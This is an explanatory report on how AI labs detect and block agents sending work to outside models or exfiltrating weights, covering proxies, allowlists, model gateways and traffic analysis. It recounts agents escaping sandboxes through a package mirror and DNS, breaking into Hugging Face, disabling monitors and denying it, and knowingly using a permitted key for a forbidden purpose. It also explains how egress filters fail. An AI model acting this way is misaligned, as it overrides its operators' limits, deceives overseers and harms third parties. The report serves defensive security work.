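# Detecting unsanctioned external model calls by AI agents inside lab infrastructure

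## What leaves a lab's network and why it matters

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task by taking actions as well as writing text. The model receives the task and a description of its tools, such as a command line or a web browser. It writes a command, the surrounding software runs it and returns the result, and the model writes the next command, sometimes for hours. AI companies, or labs, run these agents on their own networks, which also hold source code, research results and the weights (learned numbers) that make up unreleased models.

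Security teams have long monitored egress, the data that leaves a network. They use rules that block or log outbound connections, software that searches outgoing files for confidential material, and statistics that flag accounts behaving oddly. They designed most of these tools to catch human intruders and disloyal employees. An agent has good reason to run code and fetch files all day, so it is unclear whether the same tools would notice if one of its connections sent out something nobody had approved. Labs are particularly concerned that an agent could copy a model's weights out of the company or send its work to an AI model that the company does not run.

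### Where agents run and what they may reach

Much of the work that employees give agents is programming, such as repairing a testing system. AI News reported that OpenAI's internal monitoring reviews tens of millions of trajectories, which are records of what a coding agent did during a job. These agents often have the same access as whoever started them. In an account of that monitoring, OpenAI described a model that logged in to other machines under its owner's name without a good reason, and tried but failed to log in to colleagues' machines.

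Agents also run during training, when a model attempts practice tasks and software adjusts its weights according to the scores, and during evaluations, which measure what a model can do. One set of cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI in July 2026 launched tens of thousands of agents, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an outside evaluation group that OpenAI let in afterwards.

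Those evaluations ended with agents breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each run had its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment with a command line, Python, a browser and a package installer. Engineers controlled the network boundary separately. Some workloads were meant to have no internet or tools. Others could install software from package mirrors, which are internal copies of public software libraries, or read web pages through a cache that applied central rules. OpenAI also trains its models to start helper agents through an official tool, so requests to the lab's own models are routine traffic.

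A machine without direct internet access may not be isolated if it can reach these services. A package mirror, for example, has to fetch its packages from outside the network, and a workload may be able to get out through it. Such a route through a permitted internal service is an indirect path. OpenAI's agents used one in July.

Calls to another company's models can also be legitimate. Docker, which makes software for running agents, documents a setting that lists models from OpenAI and Anthropic and lets the agent switch between them based on difficulty and cost. A lab might approve similar calls to compare its model with a competitor's or to grade answers. A defender therefore has to know whether anyone approved a request to an outside model before treating it as a sign of trouble.

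### The two events, and others that resemble them

Weight exfiltration is the copying of a model's parameters out of the lab without permission. Whoever holds the copy can run or retrain the model on their own hardware, where the lab can neither monitor it nor recover it. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a study by the security company Irregular, showed that further training started by an agent could remove learned refusals from a model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the storage of its most advanced models, alongside their development and use, as a possible source of severe harm, which includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

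An external model call is a request from an agent to an AI model that the lab does not run. It is unsanctioned if nobody authorised it. This definition excludes a good deal of odd behaviour that involves no outside model, including three incidents that each deserve some kind of alarm. OpenAI described a model that opened a second session of Codex, the company's own coding agent, with looser settings than the job needed. METR counted roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanging messages on a board that nobody had approved. In Irregular's experiments, an agent on a routine maintenance job retrained and replaced the model that powered it, without being told to.

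An agent can reach the internet without stealing weights or calling another model. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that in September 2026 researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki for software developers. The article mentions neither stolen weights nor a request to another model. An agent can also break into somebody else's system. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) describes a lab test in which Xbow, a security firm, forgot to switch on its guardrails. Its agent broke into a system, stole credentials and used them to explore the target's Slack workspace.

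These events are easy to confuse because they can follow one another. OpenAI dates the start of its agents' public internet access to 8 July and the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to 11–13 July. A defender who detected that access when it began would have had about three days before the break-in. An agent can also make an unsanctioned model call without escaping from anything, if the lab already permits connections to the model's provider for another purpose.

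Investigators cannot tell from a network alarm alone which event set it off. Scientific American reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, declared a security incident after general monitoring picked up unusual traffic. Its investigators found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 test runs, including an agent's sustained and possibly deceptive attempt to get code past a human maintainer. They could not have learned this from the traffic data. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* describes an agent from a lab associated with Alibaba that began mining cryptocurrency. That was a misuse of computing power and had little to do with model weights or outside models.

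### What an outside call gives away

An agent that asks another model for help has to explain the problem, which means sending whatever it has been working on. That may be unreleased code, an error log, experimental results, or a password from a configuration file. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) points out that conventional software keeps a secret inside a dedicated store and a few trusted processes. In an agent system, by contrast, several components may copy anything that enters the model's context, the text it is currently working from. A request to an outside provider adds a copy on machines that the lab cannot search or wipe.

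Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, provides some evidence that agents do send out such material. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) scanned its posts and comments and found 572 strings in the format of access keys, from 101 agents, and 6,128 references to the agents' own instructions, from 2,119 agents. The paper's total of 25,376 potential security issues counts pattern matches, so some will be harmless. About a fifth were attempts to manipulate other agents, which leak nothing, and a single agent produced almost a third of the total. The agents posted in public and mostly belonged to hobbyists and small operators, so a lab's agents may behave better. Still, confidential material does leave in ordinary outbound messages, without anyone stealing it in the usual sense.

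The lab also loses oversight. Labs increasingly rely on transcript monitors, which are classifiers or models that read an agent's reasoning and actions and flag suspect ones. If an agent sends the difficult part of a task to an external model, the monitor can read at most the question and the answer, because the reasoning in between took place on another company's servers. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a proposal for tracing agents to their operators, relies on vendors logging each call to a hosted model against an account. That record helps the vendor, but the lab would have to ask for it, and would first have to know that the call took place and under whose account.

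Misconduct that stays inside a lab's network is easier to investigate. When METR investigated the July incident, it could read about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning because OpenAI ran the models. Internal records can also have gaps. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two agents that switched off or weakened monitoring during coding jobs in October, one of which then denied it to the programmer. A lab can close such gaps by logging at the server that runs its own model, but it has no server to log when the model belongs to someone else.

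The outside model's answer also enters the lab's network. It may end up in the lab's code or in the training data for the lab's next model, and nobody at the lab will know where it came from.

### A terabyte against twenty kilobytes

The two events differ enormously in size, and this decides which tools have a chance. Take a weight file of 1 terabyte, or 10¹² bytes. At one or two bytes per weight, which are common storage formats, that is a model with between half a trillion and a trillion weights. Now take a request of 5,000 tokens, the word fragments in which language models handle text. A token of English averages about four characters, so the request comes to roughly 20,000 bytes, or 20 KB. Then

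10¹² ÷ (2 × 10⁴) = 5 × 10⁷.

The weight file is about fifty million times larger than the request. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, the file would take a little over two hours to send and the request less than a fifth of a millisecond. An agent making one such request every second would need about nineteen months to send as much data as the file contains.

Even long requests are much smaller than the weights. A request of a million tokens is about 4 MB, and a hundred of them come to 400 MB, so the weights are still 2,500 times larger. Other files can fall between a short request and the weights in size. OpenAI reported that during the July incident its agents took a private file of 731 MB, less than a thousandth of a terabyte, and re-uploaded another of 16 MB, as much data as 800 short model requests.

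Monitoring traffic volume is therefore a good way to detect weight exfiltration. A lab can set the alarm far above a normal workload's traffic and still far below a terabyte, provided that it totals outbound traffic over time rather than per connection. The same alarm is nearly useless against an external model call, because lowering the threshold to 20 KB would flag almost every code upload and file transfer on the network. A lab has to detect small requests by other means, such as their destination, the workload that sent them, or their contents.

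### How to measure a detector

Four measures describe how well these tools work. The detection rate is the share of real events that a detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged events that are real. Time to detection is how long it takes after an event for somebody responsible to recognise it.

When harmless events vastly outnumber real ones, a detector can have a low false-positive rate and still have low precision, meaning that most of its alarms are false. The detection rate is hard to calculate because it requires a count of the events that the detector missed. According to AI News, OpenAI's monitor for coding agents caught every incident that employees had reported and found others that they had not. The number of incidents that escaped both the employees and the monitor is unknown.

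The same monitor flags misbehaviour within 30 minutes, but people then need time to respond. In the July incident, OpenAI did not find evidence linking its agents to the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July, twelve days after the agents had first reached the internet.

### Whether it has happened

As of early December 2026, no known public account describes an agent inside a lab's own infrastructure handing work to an outside model without permission. The nearest documented case comes from a research benchmark, *PostTrainBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can take over post-training, the later stage of training that turns a raw model into a useful one. Some of its tasks use an OpenAI model for scoring, so the researchers gave the agents a working access key but prohibited using it to generate training data. About two and a half hours into one run, an agent acknowledged this rule in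 writing. After hours of failed attempts, with about three hours left, it ran a script that had GPT-4o mini write a few hundred training examples. The researchers suspect that the rule had by then dropped out of the agent's context window, the limited text a model can take in at once.

Except for its setting, this case meets the definition of an unsanctioned external model call. It is difficult for a defender because the destination was permitted and the key was genuine. Only the purpose of the call broke the rule, and a list of approved destinations doesn't restrict what calls are used for.

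Other candidates are weaker. *Rifling the drawers* (Sloan, 2026) quotes a user whose agent found access keys for OpenAI and for OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, and started using them instead of the user's subscriptions. The complaint concerns "auto-detected" providers, so this may have been a feature of the software more than a choice by the model. It also happened to a private user. OpenAI's report on the July incident mentions that agents used exposed credentials to query third-party services, but it does not identify the services, and it is unclear whether any of them was an AI model.

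A lab should probably take little comfort from the lack of known cases. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI did not publicly disclose the wiki episode until outsiders had written it up. Those outsiders could do so because the wiki kept an edit history, from which they rebuilt the deleted pages. A request to a commercial model leaves no such public trace. The provider has a record of it among many legitimate requests, and the lab has one only if it was logging the connection.

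## Blocking and logging outbound connections

A lab that wants its own record of outbound requests usually gets one from egress filtering, which allows or blocks each outbound connection according to set rules and logs the attempt. Companies that make coding agents now ship such filters with their products and document in some detail how they work. OpenAI and Anthropic have published less about the filters on their own research clusters, but what they have described follows the same pattern.

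### The path of a request

When an agent runs a command in a well-built sandbox, for example to download a package from a public software library, the command has no direct route to the internet. It can reach only a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections on its behalf. Sandboxes usually point programs to the proxy through a setting, but some programs ignore it. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, the manual for a sandbox made for agents, describes a solution in which each sandbox has a separate virtual network whose only exit is the proxy. The documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, describes a similar arrangement on Linux, where a program that ignores the setting cannot connect.

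The proxy receives the destination's name and a port, a number that indicates the kind of service. It checks them against an allowlist of destinations that the workload may reach and refuses everything else by default. OpenShell's rules also specify which program may make each connection, so a rule can let a package installer reach the package library while refusing the same destination to a different program. To enforce this, OpenShell's proxy reads the operating system's record of which program opened the connection and computes a fingerprint of the program file the first time the program appears. If someone swaps the file during the session, the fingerprint no longer matches and the proxy refuses the connection.

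The next step is the name lookup, which turns the destination's name into a numeric address. Networks often do this first, but in OpenShell and Claude Code the proxy does it after checking the allowlist. A lookup log shows which machine looked up which name, but not what it sent afterwards. The proxy then checks the address too, because a permitted name can lead to a machine inside the company, such as the internal databases NVIDIA gives as an example. OpenAI's Codex makes a comparable check and refuses any name whose lookup fails or times out. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* calls the check best-effort and advises anyone who may face a hostile lookup service to add controls lower in the network.

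So far the proxy has checked only where a request is going. Most internet traffic is encrypted. Once the proxy approves a destination, the program and the remote server set up an encrypted tunnel through the proxy, which passes along bytes it cannot read.

| Part of the request | Without decryption | With decryption |
|---|---|---|
| Destination name and port, as the program gave them | Visible | Visible |
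| Program that connected, if the proxy can query the machine | Visible | Visible |
| Time and number of bytes | Visible | Visible |
| Path (which page or function of the site) | Hidden | Visible |
| Type of request (fetching or submitting) | Hidden | Visible |
| Access key or account | Hidden | Visible |
| Text of the request and the reply | Hidden | Visible |

For a 5,000-token request to an outside model, a log without decryption would show which program sent about 20 KB, to which host, and at what second. That is enough to start an inquiry if the host belongs to a model provider, but it is very weak evidence of a model call if the host offers hundreds of services.

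To decrypt traffic, the proxy makes one encrypted connection with the program and another with the server, and reads the data in between. A program would normally reject this because the proxy is not the server it asked for, so the operator installs a certificate in the sandbox that makes programs accept the proxy. OpenShell does this by default, with a new certificate authority for each sandbox. Anthropic's guide to deploying agents securely describes the same method and warns that managing the certificates adds complexity. Some servers also require a certificate from the program, which the proxy cannot supply. OpenShell lets operators exempt those connections, which the proxy then passes on without reading.

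A proxy can decrypt traffic without inspecting it. Claude Code's proxy does not decrypt traffic by default, and an experimental option decrypts it to insert credentials but does not filter content. A decrypting proxy also handles passwords and unreleased code in readable form, so a lab has to protect it about as carefully as the systems behind it.

The last step is to log the blocked connection and alert someone. OpenShell records the host, port, program and reason for each refusal, according to NVIDIA's *What is the best way to prevent any AI agent traffic* (2026). GitHub's documentation says the firewall for its coding agent, Copilot, adds a warning to the agent's proposed code change, with the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. A developer reviewing the change will see the warning without opening a security log. Nobody reads every output of a training run, so a lab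 needs software to turn those log entries into alerts and send them to someone who can stop the job.

### Refused connections as evidence

In a sandbox with a short allowlist, a refused connection usually means that the list is missing a necessary destination or that a program tried to reach one it had no reason to contact. The log entry helps distinguish the two. A refused request to a package site probably calls for a new rule, while a refused request to a commercial model provider, from a job with no reason to use one, is close to direct evidence of an attempted external model call. The lab gets this evidence without reading any content and before any data reaches the provider.

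Teams often forget to list destinations their agents need, though. NVIDIA recommends starting with a minimal list and reading the refusals to find what is missing. OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, a guide to the cloud version of Codex, says that finding the right domains may take some trial and error. While a team is still adjusting its list, most refusals in the log will be harmless.

A blocked connection can also give early warning. On 9 July 2026, two days before the break-in at Hugging Face began, OpenAI's outbound controls blocked an agent's direct attempt to reach the internet. The agent then reached it through the internal package service. A responder who sees a blocked attempt has good reason to check what the same workload did next. OpenAI's plan after the incident includes alerts on both successful and failed attempts to bypass network restrictions.

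Some filters hold a connection for approval instead of refusing it outright. OpenShell blocks an unlisted destination and shows the request to an operator. If the operator approves it, the destination stays open until somebody destroys and recreates that sandbox. In one of Claude Code's modes, the agent must list the hosts that each command needs, and a classifier reviews the list together with the command. Approval opens those hosts only to that command, and only while it runs. Approving hosts per command seems safer for long jobs, since a sandbox that keeps every approval may end up with a very long allowlist after many hours.

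### Rules finer than a destination

A rule that allows connections to a destination also allows access to every service the destination offers. Anthropic warns that allowing a domain as broad as GitHub's can open a path for exfiltration. Developers routinely download code from GitHub, but anyone with an account can also upload to it.

One remedy is to filter by path. In an example from Copilot's documentation, a rule for a company's package server allows requests to the whole server and all its subdomains. A narrower rule allows only one project's folder on that server, so a request for a neighbouring project fails.

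Outbound rules can also filter requests by type. Codex's cloud version can limit an agent to requests that fetch information and block those that submit, change or delete it. Commercial model services normally receive prompts through requests that submit information, so this rule would stop an ordinary model call even to a permitted domain. A fetch still sends a small amount of data, so the rule reduces the risk of a leak but does not eliminate it.

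Filtering by account is harder than filtering by destination, which cannot distinguish the lab's own account from a stranger's account at the same provider. The account, path and request type are all in the encrypted part of the request, so a lab has to decrypt it to filter on any of them. For model requests, it is easier to keep API keys away from the agent altogether.

### The model gateway

A model gateway is an internal service that handles and logs all permitted model requests. In OpenShell, the agent sends its model requests to one internal address. The gateway attaches the provider's access key and forwards each request to the model the operator has chosen, which may be an outside service or one on the company's own hardware. The agent never holds the key. The providers' addresses are not on the allowlist, so the proxy blocks any direct call to them, as NVIDIA explains.

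This arrangement makes unsanctioned calls much easier to spot. Approved requests appear in the gateway's log, and a direct request to any other provider appears in the log of refusals. An agent that finds a key in a configuration file can't use it, because the agent cannot reach the provider. The protection fails if an operator adds a provider's address to the allowlist, perhaps because a program won't work otherwise. NVIDIA advises against ever doing this, because an agent with a stolen key could then bypass the gateway.

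GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a similar design for agents that run inside automated software workflows. Ordinarily, every process in these workflows can read the same credentials. GitHub assumes that an agent will try to read things it shouldn't and misuse the channels it has, so it puts the agent in its own container, an isolated package of software. A firewall, a proxy for model requests and a gateway for tools run in separate containers, and the proxy and gateway hold the credentials. The firewall logs destinations, the proxy logs details of model requests and responses, and the gateway logs the agent's tool calls. An investigator can combine these logs to reconstruct a run.

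Claude Code can apply the same idea to other credentials. A command receives only a placeholder, and the proxy substitutes the real value when the request goes to an approved host, so a placeholder that leaks anywhere else is useless.

A gateway could have recorded the requests of the PostTrainBench agent that had GPT-4o mini write training examples, but it would not have stopped them, since the researchers had approved that model for scoring. A gateway receives model requests in readable form, as Anthropic's deployment guide notes, so a lab can choose to keep the full text without decrypting any other traffic. If the lab logged only metadata, such as each request's time and size, the log would show a few hundred extra calls but not that they were producing training data.

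### How filters fail, and what the labs changed

Anthropic's computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). Most of that work came from a company-wide security effort that began in April, before the summer's incidents. OpenAI said the same month that it was restricting its research clusters to a small set of approved destinations. High-risk workloads there may use only a service that supplies stored copies of web content. Other research workloads need case-by-case approval to use that service, including for live pages.

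Blocking outbound connections by default would not have been enough to prevent OpenAI's July incident, because the direct route to the internet was already closed. The agents went through the package mirror instead, and a flaw in a shared service like this can give every sandbox it serves access to the internet. OpenAI removed the mirror from the affected environment and said it was isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that high-risk workloads could still reach. Anthropic has also retired shared internal services and now requires the remaining ones to verify each other's identity before they communicate.

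OpenAI also placed high-risk workloads behind two separate layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster. Further controls are meant to stop a workload, or a service that an agent has taken over, from changing its own network boundaries or opening new routes. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) summarises the goal as preventing a single compromise from automatically leading to wider network access.

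The value of a second layer depends on whether it fails independently of the first. Suppose that each layer misses one attempt in a hundred. If the failures are unrelated, both layers miss

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or one attempt in ten thousand. If both layers trust the same internal service and an agent gains control of it, the agent may pass both at once, and the second layer adds nothing. Labs therefore have to remove indirect paths as well as add layers.

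OpenAI had not found all of these paths by the end of August. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported in late September that the upgrades had proved insufficient. CircleID's *OpenAI Agent Bypasses Internet Restrictions Through DNS* describes how the name-lookup service became an indirect path to an external chatbot for a research agent in training. If the agent was asking the chatbot for help, this was an unsanctioned external model call inside a lab, and the earlier statement that no public account describes one needs correcting. Name lookup is easy to overlook because almost every connection depends on it. One published countermeasure is to give the sandbox no lookup service. In a hardened container setup that Anthropic documents, lookups from inside the container fail, and a proxy outside it makes any permitted connections.

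Blocking can also fail through simple misconfiguration. In three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, its models reached real systems from an outside partner's test environment without having to break out, because someone had left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic concluded that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the environment's configuration. It now asks partners who run cybersecurity tests on its pre-release models with reduced safeguards to permit only one outside connection by default, to the model's own API (the interface programs use to send it requests). The access keys stay outside the test environment, and partners must verify the setup before every evaluation. They should also let the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access. When Anthropic reviewed its own recent evaluations, it found several misconfigurations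 that models had used, though none had led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

A correct configuration may be wrong within days because engineers change these systems constantly. OpenAI is building tools that use its own models to test network restrictions regularly, along with automated probes that check whether the controls still work. These tests seem at least as important as the rules themselves, because when a filter stops blocking connections, its log shows no refusals and can make the network look secure.

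Destinations that carry both good and bad traffic are harder to handle, because blocking them also stops legitimate work. Path rules and limits on request types help. GitHub goes further in its agent workflows by holding all of the agent's writes until the agent has finished. Software then checks them, removes secrets and enforces limits, such as at most three proposed code changes per run. OpenAI applies intrusion, exfiltration and volume detection to connections it has approved. A filter that doesn't decrypt traffic has to rely on the destination name the program supplies, and the traffic may go somewhere else. Anthropic recommends a proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic for stronger guarantees.

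Filters can also cover less than their operators assume. Copilot's firewall applies to processes the agent starts through its command line, but not to separate tool servers or the steps that prepare its environment. GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall and that it is not a comprehensive security solution. Claude Code's sandbox likewise covers the agent's commands but not its built-in web tools. Anthropic suggests running the whole agent process inside a container, virtual machine or similar boundary, so that one set of network rules applies to everything it does.

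### What strict filtering costs research

Coding agents need to download other people's software. The preset allowlist for Codex's cloud version has 71 domains, most of them sites for programming languages, operating systems and packages. It also includes the main domains of GitHub, Google and Microsoft, which offer many services besides packages. Adding domains to an allowlist means fewer jobs fail because something is missing, but it also gives an agent more places to send data.

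Splitting a job into two phases avoids part of this problem. In Codex's cloud version, a setup stage with full internet access installs the necessary software. OpenAI then removes any stored secrets, and the agent starts work offline by default. This works well when somebody can predict what the job will need, but less well for open-ended research, where an agent may discover partway through that it needs another library. For web research, Codex by default searches an index of stored results instead of opening live pages. This limits the agent's contact with outside sites, but the results may be out of date.

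Some tools do not work behind a filter. Claude Code's documentation lists Docker commands, most database drivers and several common ways of connecting to remote machines. Users can exempt such a tool from the sandbox, but the tool then runs with their full access and can connect to any host.

Strict rules on individual requests can also interrupt legitimate work. OpenShell's rules on request types start in a mode that logs violations but lets the traffic through. NVIDIA recommends reviewing those logs before switching to blocking, because untested rules may break the agent's workflow.

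Rebuilding environments that were already in use disrupted the labs most. OpenAI paused work in its research clusters that ran code or used tools capable of reaching the internet, then reviewed each workload before letting it resume. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that the stricter requirements had taken substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays to frontier research. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Its security effort, which covered much more than networks, had already taken about 150 product engineers off their usual work.

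In October, OpenAI said it would no longer let frontier models reach the internet during training, as Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. This should simplify detection, because any outbound connection from such a run would be unauthorized. However, the agents will still need packages and reference material, and the internal services that supply them will need the same scrutiny as the internet connections they replace.

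## Recognising a call to an outside model

In a sandbox with a short allowlist, a blocked request to a model provider is easy to interpret. Many lab machines have wider access, and an agent may also find a permitted service that forwards its request. A defender then has to pick the model call out of a great deal of other traffic.

### The provider's address

The easiest signal to use is the name or numeric address of the machine that the agent contacts. A defender needs a log of connections or name lookups and a list of addresses that belong to model services, but does not have to decrypt any traffic.

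Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, compiled a list of 184 AI services and tools for Agent Detector, a program that looks for AI agents on company laptops. Only 50 of the entries belong to model providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Another 29 are platforms that run openly available models for customers, and 25 are aggregators, which resell many companies' models through one interface. The rest include chatbot websites, coding tools and gateways. A defender who listed only the well-known providers would miss most of the places where an agent could reach an outside model.

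A connection to an address that handles only model requests is strong evidence of a model call. Anthropic publishes a range of numeric addresses for its API, so a defender can identify a connection to it even without the hostname. Many other providers use content-delivery networks, whose machines also serve unrelated websites, so a numeric address on one of these networks is weak evidence. Hostnames can also be ambiguous. Eight of the 184 entries also carry traffic unrelated to running models, and a connection to Hugging Face's main site may be a dataset download.

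The program that made the connection also matters. Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025), a report on espionage malware of the same name, includes a search that lists every program on a network that contacted OpenAI's API, with the number of devices and days. A program with no reason to use AI should stand out in that list. However, the malware used OpenAI's service only to pass messages to and from its operators. OpenAI's review found that the account had made a limited number of API calls and had not otherwise used its models or services. An alert based on the address would have been useful, but it would have misidentified the traffic as a model call.

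Matching a numeric address to a name can be difficult after the fact. Agent Detector relies on the laptop's temporary record of name lookups, which lasts one to five minutes for the providers tested. Canale and Soulis had test agents hold connections open to four providers on shared networks and scanned every 15 seconds for six minutes. Over three repetitions, the scans identified the provider 168 times out of 288. A lab can avoid this problem by keeping its lookup logs or by using a proxy that records the name when the connection opens. A proxy that gets the name from the program can also record it when the connection uses Encrypted Client Hello, a recent standard that hides the server name at the start of an encrypted connection and may prevent equipment that only watches passing traffic from seeing it.

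Any list of providers goes out of date. Canale and Soulis found that an earlier version of their list lacked one of Anthropic's published ranges. Kassa, Bonacci and Wang (2026), in *Fighting AI with AI*, had the same problem when they tried to block chatbots during university exams, because new services and aggregators appear faster than people can add them by hand. Their design collects candidate sites from news pages, code repositories and the network's lookup logs, then uses a language model to classify each site by its content as a general-purpose chatbot or not.

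The researchers tested the classifier on 126 sites, half of them chatbots. The best of three models reached an F1 score of 0.839, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and detection rate. Misses were more common than false alarms. Some sites blocked the automated reader, and the models misjudged some aggregators. When the researchers put all 63 chatbots on the blocklist, the filter stopped every one, so the hard part was finding them. A lab could use the same method to review its lookup logs for unfamiliar model services. It would need a different question for the classifier, because an agent can use a service that has no chat page.

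### What companies learned from employees

Before companies had AI agents, they already had to look for employees using unapproved AI services, which security teams call shadow AI. Employees do not reliably disclose this use. In a 2025 survey of 48,000 people that Canale and Soulis cite, 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing their AI use.

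The usual approach is to compare web traffic with a catalogue of cloud services. Microsoft's catalogue lists more than 31,000 applications, and its discovery tool cannot find any that are not listed. This approach works better for chatbots that people open in a browser than for agents, because a network log often shows a connection without the program that made it. An approved application and an unapproved script that call the same provider then look identical.

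A different approach is to watch for behaviour typical of agents, such as keeping a connection open while running commands. Canale and Soulis tested this with 12 artificial agents, most of which contacted real model services using invalid keys and ran harmless commands. They compared these with nine harmless workloads, including three "behavioural twins" that ran the same scripts as the agents but contacted an ordinary service, such as a package index, instead of a model.

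Two detection rules that looked only at connections and commands flagged all three twins and an ordinary package installation. Their precision was about 0.7. Agent Detector, which also checks what is at the other end of the connection, flagged none of the nine and found all 12 agents in most of its five runs. The test favoured Agent Detector because the researchers had corrected the program after seeing it fail on some of these same cases, used a single laptop, and scanned within seconds of each agent's start. When they scanned at random moments for an agent that connected only intermittently, they found it in 15 of 40 scans.

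The finding about twins should apply even more strongly inside a lab, where almost every workload opens connections and runs commands all day. The destination still distinguishes a model call from a package download. Lists of installed software are less useful. A detector that matched the names of known AI programs found none of the 12 agents because they were plain scripts, and a lab's agents constantly write new scripts.

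A sensor on a host machine generally cannot detect the programs and connections inside its virtual machines or containers, which is where labs run their agents, so the lab has to observe them at the sandbox's proxy or from inside the sandbox. Agent Detector responds to a finding by showing the employee a notice about company policy, on the reasonable assumption that most people mean well and didn't know the rule. A notice may have little effect on an agent, since the one in PostTrainBench broke a rule it had acknowledged in writing.

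### Access keys and embedded prompts

Commercial model services usually require an access key, which identifies the account to charge. A defender who cannot decrypt the traffic and has no model gateway cannot see the key in transit, but can search for it in the files and settings of the machine making the request.

Providers give their keys recognisable structures, which makes this kind of search practical. *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild*, from the security company SentinelOne, describes a search for such keys in a year's worth of files from VirusTotal, a large shared collection of suspicious files. The search found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys. Most were leaks with no malicious purpose, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*. A key in a file shows that a program may be able to call a model, but not that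 it has done so or that anyone would object.

The researchers therefore also searched for prompts, the written instructions that a program sends to a model, and had a language model judge whether each prompt looked malicious. SentinelOne's *Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys* reports that the two searches uncovered several previously unknown samples, including MalTerminal, which may be the earliest known malware built around a language model. The researchers found it through the key and prompts that its makers had to include in the program, without a network alarm.

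Prompts would be a much weaker signal in an AI lab, where much of the code consists of instructions to models. Keys are more promising if the lab knows which ones it has issued. It could store a one-way fingerprint of each and look closer at any other provider key it finds in a sandbox. This would catch an agent that had picked up a key from outside the lab, but not one that misused a key it was supposed to have, as in PostTrainBench.

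Searches of this kind can create security risks and false alarms. Agent Detector records that a key is present but never its value, so that nobody can steal keys from its reports. An early version raised a false alarm over a loop of ordinary version-control commands. The loop had inherited a user account setting that named a model service, and the program treated this setting as proof of a connection. The researchers changed the rule to require an actual connection.

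### The format of a request

A decrypted model request is fairly easy to recognise because it typically names a model and contains a list of messages. *NetEcho* (2025), a study of information leaks from model services, notes that the services' interfaces largely follow a standard set by OpenAI. One rule can therefore recognise requests to many providers, including those missing from every address list, so checking the format is a good complement to checking the address.

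The shared request format also causes false alarms. Software that runs models on a company's own hardware often uses it, so a lab's helper agents, automated graders and internal chatbots may all produce requests that match the detection rule. Most of these requests never leave the network, so a lab can exclude them by applying the rule only to outbound traffic. Approved calls to other companies' models will still match.

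A request in the right format may also have nothing to do with a model. While searching for malware that used language models, researchers at Akamai examined a file that they expected to be another program generating code with one, but its traffic had only been made to look like model requests. They had noticed the file because it matched several of their search rules and VirusTotal already marked it as malicious, so the evidence was again in the file.

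Checking a request's format can also miss model calls, because a request that reaches a model by an indirect path may look like other traffic at the point where the lab inspects it. The OpenAI agent that reached a chatbot through the name-lookup service is probably an example. A rule for name lookups would have had a better chance of catching it than a rule for model requests.

### The size and timing of encrypted replies

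A defender who cannot decrypt a connection can still measure it. Most model services stream their replies, sending small pieces while the model is still writing. Encryption hides the text but adds only a roughly constant amount to each piece:

size of encrypted piece = size of original piece + constant.

Anyone watching the connection can see the size of each packet and the time between packets, both of which depend on what the model is writing and how fast.

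*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) measured how much this sequence reveals. The two Microsoft researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and put each one 100 times to 28 commercial models. They mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations from sizes and timings alone, and tested them on wordings held out of training.

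Few real conversations concern money laundering, so the researchers projected their results to traffic with 10,000 other conversations for each one on the topic. In this projection, every alarm was correct for 17 of the 28 models at detection rates of up to 20%. An eavesdropper could trust these alarms but would miss at least four in five conversations about money laundering. For some other models, precision (the share of alarms that are correct) fell sharply as the detection rate rose. With Claude 3 Haiku, precision was 100% when the classifier caught 5% of the target conversations and 2.3% when it caught 10%, or about 43 alarms for each correct one. These figures extrapolate from a much smaller test, and the researchers advise reading them conservatively.

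*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) later used similar measurements to identify the model. The team ran ten openly available models on their own server and sent each model 60 prompts, repeating each prompt 100 times, for a total of 60,000 interactions. Their classifier identified the right model with 97.7% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy was still 92% with 20 candidate models, but in one test, rewording the prompts reduced it from 93.2% to 69.5%.

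The researchers also recorded teams of agents working on ten kinds of task, such as fixing bugs or analysing contracts. A classifier given one agent's encrypted traffic identified the team's task 66.5% of the time when the agents talked directly to each other and 78% when a central planner coordinated them. A classifier trained on one arrangement did much worse on the other. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) identified the agent itself from its traffic with an F1 score of 0.866.

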